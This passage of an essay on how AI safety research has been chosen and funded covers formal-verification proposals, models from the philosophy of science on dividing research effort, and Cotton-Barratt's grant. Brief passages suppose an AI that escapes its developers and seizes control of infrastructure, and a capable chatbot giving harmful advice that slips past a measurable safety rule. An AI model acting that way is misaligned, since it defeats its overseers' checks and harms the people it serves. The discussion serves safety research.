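- It could forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful. Someone would have to extract beliefs from a neural network reliably, and even then people disagree about what counts as harm.
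- It could forbid something measurable that usually accompanies harm. A capable AI may find advice that does harm without triggering the measure.

They suggest two ways around this. One is to specify the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues suggest, but this doesn't help with a chatbot, because the harm happens in the conversation itself. The other is to use a rule that is stricter than necessary. An AI that can output only a number of kilowatts has little opportunity to persuade anyone, but the same restriction would make a chatbot useless.

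Ammann's document proposes limiting the probability of harm relative to a baseline in which the system does nothing. But doing nothing can be unsafe, both for a grid controller during a surge in demand and for Amodei and colleagues' robot with the heavy box, so engineers have to choose a sensible default for each application.

Some specialists doubt that missing specifications are a problem only for AI. In 2025, Galois published *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article about ordinary software by the company's Mike Dodds. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of the testing library Hypothesis described gaps between the property people want, the specification, the program and reality.

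Supporters still have a strong argument where a specification exists. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* points out that a proof can rule out an attack that nobody foresaw, which makes proofs attractive against an opponent cleverer than the defenders. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds that the prospect of superhuman AI could justify protecting a power grid far more heavily than the threat from human attackers would. An AI that had escaped its developers might then find it much harder to seize control.

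### Old and new compared

| | Proposals of 2014–2015 | Guaranteed safe AI, 2023–2024 | ARIA's cybersecurity work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want to prove | The AI's components behave as specified, or its successors keep its goals | The risk of harm stays below an agreed limit, according to a world model | Attackers can't break stated security rules |
| Object of the proof | The AI itself | The AI or its decisions, plus the hardware around it | Ordinary software, including software that runs AI |
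| Who writes the proof | Human specialists | Mostly AI, with a simple checker | AI agents, with people reviewing the specifications |
| Cost | About 20 person-years for a small kernel, the best precedent | Unknown, as nobody has built a general system | Part of a £59 million programme, in eight-week sprints |

Today's programmes have dropped three assumptions from 2014. Russell and colleagues expected engineers to prove properties of an AI's separate modules, but the newer framework allows for an AI that nobody can separate into modules. MIRI's idealised agents acted only on what they could prove. A gatekeeper doesn't need such an agent, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle to it. People also no longer expect human experts to do most of the proving. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries show that this last change has happened even faster than its supporters predicted.

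Omohundro's first stage, tightly confined AI, has survived almost unchanged. Dalrymple and colleagues list chips that provably work only in one place, for a limited time or until someone switches them off. Both plans also use a confined AI to help build safer systems. Dalrymple and colleagues imagined a prover trained only on mathematics and computer science that never acts on the world. But in 2026, general-purpose models write most of the impressive proofs, and these models have broad knowledge of the world and also act in it as agents.

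A sound proof checker makes this tolerable for proofs, but it offers no protection when AI helps write the specification or the world model. Ammann says that how much AI can contribute to formal methods still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and lists this dependence among the programme's open questions. ARIA is watching whether it can expect leading models to remain steerable until 2030.

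## How should research be chosen when nobody knows which kind of AI will win?

ARIA moved £18 million in 2025 because leading AI models had improved faster than its programme director expected. Funders ten years earlier had a harder decision because they didn't know whether advanced AI would learn from data, reason from explicit rules or work in some way nobody had thought of. A safety method for one kind of AI might be useless for another. Philosophers of science have studied the similar problem of how a community should divide its effort between rival theories.

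### Why some people should back the less likely theory

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists in 1787 who consider an old theory of combustion 51% likely and its new rival 49% likely. If they all work on the theory they think more likely, nobody works on the new one. Then a single experiment reverses the percentages, and they all switch theories. Each chemist is behaving reasonably, but someone directing their research who wanted to find the truth would keep some of them on each theory.

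Kitcher makes the argument exact with a second story, about a molecule whose structure chemists can look for with X-rays or by building models. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. Suppose there are ten chemists, k is 0.2, and p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models. If all ten use X-rays, they have a 51.9% chance of finding the structure. If three of them build models instead, the chance rises to 58.7%, the best they can do. With N chemists in total, splitting them pays when

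ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Here the left side is 0.69 and the right side is 2. If k were 0.05, the right side would be 0.5 and all ten should use X-rays.

Nobody has to order three chemists to use the worse method. Suppose all the chemists want a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will then prefer the less crowded method. In this example one chemist builds models, which gives the group a 55.5% chance of success. Selfish chemists therefore do better as a group than chemists who all follow the evidence, but they still fall short of the best possible result.

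The argument is weaker for methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. A chemist who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so the group may all stay with the favoured method even when it ought to split. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move an entire team to the other method. If the community is barely large enough for one method, everyone should use the better one.

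Kitcher accepts that real scientists don't know these probabilities. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the model, and *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of Weisberg's research, offers an alternative that treats research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists discover only by exploring it. This is closer to the situation in AI safety in 2015, when nobody could have put a number on k for theorem proving.

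### Agreeing too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how scientists learn which approach is better. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe his basic model, in which a group of doctors chooses between two drugs:

1. The old drug is known to work for 50% of patients. The new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors can't tell whether the true figure is 50.1% or 49.9%.
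2. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and prescribes whichever drug seems better.
3. The doctors update their opinions using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to.
4. If they all go back to the old drug, nobody collects any more evidence about the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent.

Zollman found that doctors who all share their results agree sooner but are more often wrong. One unlucky series of patients can make them all give up on a new drug at once. When doctors talk to only a few colleagues, some don't hear about the bad results and keep trying the drug.

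His real example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, because the researcher had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most scientists then ignored the bacterial theory for over 20 years. The theory was correct, and two researchers who revived it won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with larger groups, more data and bigger differences between the drugs. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time and the two drugs were almost equally good. Otherwise it slowed everyone down. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn that measures to keep scientists' approaches diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Zollman had found an extreme case in which doctors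 who were both stubborn and poorly informed never agreed.

AI safety in 2016 met some of these conditions, since it had few researchers and little data. But safety researchers could learn which kind of AI was winning by watching AI companies, while the doctors learn about a drug only by prescribing it. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recount how deep learning gave safety researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, and more of them turned to experiments.

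Zollman's trap does apply to the safety methods themselves. Daniel Dewey doubted MIRI's theory because nobody had used anything like it to fix a real system, but if everyone stops working on the theory, nobody will produce such an example. MIRI's secrecy didn't solve this problem, because the doctors in Zollman's model still pass good results from colleague to colleague.

### Dividing ten units of effort

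Suppose a funder has ten units of effort to divide between two approaches to safety. Approach A has a 70% chance of suiting the kind of AI that people eventually build, and approach B has a 30% chance. Work on the wrong approach is worthless. Work on the right one is worth the square root of the effort, so four times the effort produces twice the value. If A gets x units, the expected value is

0.7√x + 0.3√(10 − x)

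At the best split, a little more effort adds the same value to either approach:

0.7/√x = 0.3/√(10 − x)

This makes x/(10 − x) equal to (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, so A gets about 8.4 units and B gets about 1.6. The expected value is 2.41, which is 9% more than the 2.21 from spending everything on A. Even an equal split, at 2.24, does slightly better than spending everything on A.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

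| Assumptions | Units for A | Units for B | Gain over spending everything on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.4 | 1.6 | 9% |
| A has a 50% chance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 41% |
| A has a 60% chance | 6.9 | 3.1 | 20% |
| A has a 90% chance | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Returns diminish faster (fourth root of effort) | 7.6 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Returns diminish more slowly (effort to the power ¾) | 9.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
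| B takes ten years to pay off, and there is an even chance that AI arrives first | 9.6 | 0.4 | 2% |

If returns don't diminish at all, the funder should spend everything on A. If they do diminish, but B produces nothing below a certain level of effort, splitting between A and B is still better than funding A alone as long as that level is under about 5.2 units.

The example also assumes that the funder must commit everything before anyone knows which approach is right. Suppose instead that the funder finds out with two units left, and that those units are as useful then as they would have been earlier. The best plan is to spend the first eight units on A and the last two on whichever approach turns out to be right. This has an expected value of 2.64, higher than any fixed split. Funding B early is therefore worthwhile only if researchers couldn't catch up quickly later, for example because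 B requires skills that take years to learn.

The formula can also be used to estimate the odds implied by a funding split. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition gave its three proof projects about 2.4 times as much money as its two deep-learning projects. If returns grow with the square root of funding, that split would be right for someone who thought proof was about 1.5 times as likely to matter as deep learning. The reviewers surely didn't calculate it this way, and they could fund only the people who applied.

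### The project that tried to calculate the answer

One of the competition's winners proposed making such calculations for the whole field. Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* records a grant of $119,670 to Owen Cotton-Barratt in Oxford. He planned to estimate when human-level AI might arrive and how badly people misjudge distant problems, and to allow for different AI architectures. He would combine the estimates into one probability distribution and recommend what funders and policymakers should do.

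Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, published a model of the timing question that didn't separate different kinds of AI. It compares safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that arrives "later", in 20 to 70 years. Value grows with the logarithm of effort, so one more unit is worth less the more work a problem will eventually receive. The value of work on "soon" relative to "later" is the product of three ratios. These are the median answers from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

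- Probability: "soon" was 0.22 times as likely as "later".
- Relevance: present work on "soon" was 1.5 times as likely to be useful, because people see near problems more clearly.
- Neglect: "later" would eventually receive ten times as much work.

The product is 3.3, so an extra hour on "soon" was worth about three times as much, even though "soon" was much less likely. A deadline reduces the value of slow research, as the table shows, but it increases the value of work that can be ready in time, because fewer people will get the chance to do it.

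Cotton-Barratt's second model, which assumes that work done today attracts more work in future, favours "later" by about 1.5 to 1. The inputs were also very uncertain. In the first model, using the lowest answer to every question gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both scenarios deserved attention and that people might be neglecting the early one. That advice has held up, since the median forecast among MIRI's researchers in 2023 fell within the "soon" period. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later argued that funders should probably be spending more now.

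Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (2016) lists what the project had produced by September 2016. Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton had built a model of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. Cotton-Barratt had presented ideas at a one-day workshop and helped write three outlines for future research, one of them on the risks of different paths for AI research. The list doesn't include the combined probability distribution or the recommendations.

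According to the grant summary, the project's researchers did not expect advanced AI to use the architectures of 2015, a guess that now looks wrong. Kumar's article warned that people might spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for general AI to arrive on "an entirely different programming architecture". So far, most of the wasted effort has gone into safety work for architectures other than deep neural networks.

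### Five simpler rules

Funders who can't estimate the probabilities might prefer a simple rule. Five plausible ones each fit some of this history and fail elsewhere.

Researchers should prefer work that would survive a change of paradigm, though judging which work would survive also requires a forecast. The seL4 kernel is a good example of such work because its proof holds whatever program runs on top. MIRI also chose problems that it thought almost any advanced AI would face, but one of them, the Löbian obstacle, has not hindered any real system. Reluplex was designed for networks built from one kind of unit, and it proved useful because that kind became common.

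In a talk about timelines, Cotton-Barratt (2017) argued against doing only things that are useful in every scenario, because people may then miss the best opportunities. He preferred that people design each project with one main scenario in mind, while the community as a whole covers several.

**One rule is to prefer work that gives early feedback.** It would have favoured Christiano and colleagues' research on learning from human preferences, where they could see within a single project that their method worked for backflips and failed on *Qbert*. Logical induction shows why publications and high ratings are not enough: they didn't measure whether the theory would help anyone build a safer system. Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from its grantees and listed logical induction among their publications, commenting that it could "revolutionize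 agent-modeling fields like economics and game theory". MIRI gave its own work on logical uncertainty its highest rating that year, but closed the programme eight years later. Open Philanthropy used a broader test in April 2017, when it reviewed whether the competition had had the effects it expected.

Researchers and funders can decide in advance what result would make them stop. MIRI's secret search for an alternative to gradient descent might have taught outsiders more if MIRI had announced such a condition in 2018. But a fixed condition can also end a project too early. Suppose a funder in 2015 had decided to abandon verified software unless the labor required fell within five years from seL4's four hours per line of code to one. The funder would probably have given up in 2020, six years before language models began to produce such proofs with little human labor.

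**A small group should keep doing unfashionable work.** MIRI's small 2016 workshop on formal verification included Daniel Selsam, who later built Certigrad, and Jason Gross, who later worked on the proofs about open-source libraries. When AI made proofs much easier to produce, it helped to have people who already knew how to use them, though universities and other fields had trained most of those people.

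Ramana Kumar's grant illustrates Kitcher's problem of critical mass, which is that a research group can be too small. If a year of research costs $150,000, the grant would have paid for about three months, and the planned experiment stalled. In such cases, a token grant may be worse than no grant.

One strategy is to try to influence which paradigm wins. MIRI tried this most directly, but it was competing with an entire industry and failed. Preference learning is the best case in favour, because it changed how companies train chatbots, but it spread by making deep learning, the leading approach, more useful. Safety researchers seem to have had much more power over how the leading approach developed than over which approach led.

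### What a single history can teach

Any rule drawn from this record is open to the charge of hindsight, because one failure is weak evidence that a bet was foolish. Betting on an approach with a 30% chance of success can be sensible, even though it will fail seven times out of ten. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that proof-based safety had a 30% chance or a 5% chance in 2015. The probability of failure was 70% in the first case and 95% in the second, so seeing the approach fail should raise their confidence in the 5% estimate only from 50% to 58%.

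The bets on proof-based agents, verified controllers, network verifiers, ethical rules and replacements for gradient descent were also not independent. The success of deep learning affected all five, and several involved the same people and funders. Together, they therefore provide much less evidence about how to choose research than five independent bets would.

It is still unclear which kind of AI will win, and how each research bet looks depends partly on when it is judged. In 2020, formal methods would have looked costly and of little relevance to leading AI systems. By November 2026, AI systems had used them to prove security properties of the Signal app. Work on trust between agents could still become useful if AI systems begin to redesign themselves, or it could remain a branch of pure mathematics.

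The hardest question is what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. The three proof grants came to less than $340,000, so their modest results are weak evidence of what $30 million might have achieved. More money might have produced AI-written proofs several years earlier, or it might equally have paid for tools that language models later made obsolete. The competition's unsuccessful applicants would be a useful comparison, but their proposals remain confidential.

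Future funders could do better at little expense. They could record their probabilities before choosing and publish them later, so that nobody has to guess what seemed reasonable at the time. They could also choose at random among proposals of nearly equal merit and track both the funded and the rejected ones. That would give fairly good evidence about whether a grant made a difference, though it wouldn't show which kind of AI would prevail.

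### The bet on language models

Much of today's safety research is also a bet on a paradigm, because it assumes that the most dangerous AI systems will resemble current language models. A method for reading a model's written reasoning would lose most of its value if later systems didn't reason in words. Preference learning depends less on the architecture, but it needs people who can tell good behaviour from bad, and that may become impossible once the AI is much more capable than they are.

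The case for betting on language models is much stronger now than the case for any single approach was in 2015. Deep learning then led mainly in perception, while language models now write software and prove famous theorems. But these results are better evidence that language models are powerful than that nothing will replace them, particularly as companies now use AI to look for better AI.

In the square-root example, someone who is 90% sure of the leading approach should put about 1% of the total effort into the alternative, while someone who is 70% sure should put in about 16%. Both positions seem defensible, so people who largely agree about where AI is heading can differ more than tenfold on how much effort to put into alternatives.

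If AI agents can do much of the research, a field might switch to a neglected approach and master it in months, reducing the need to prepare for it now. But the same agents could help companies develop a new kind of AI just as quickly, so safety researchers might not have that much time.
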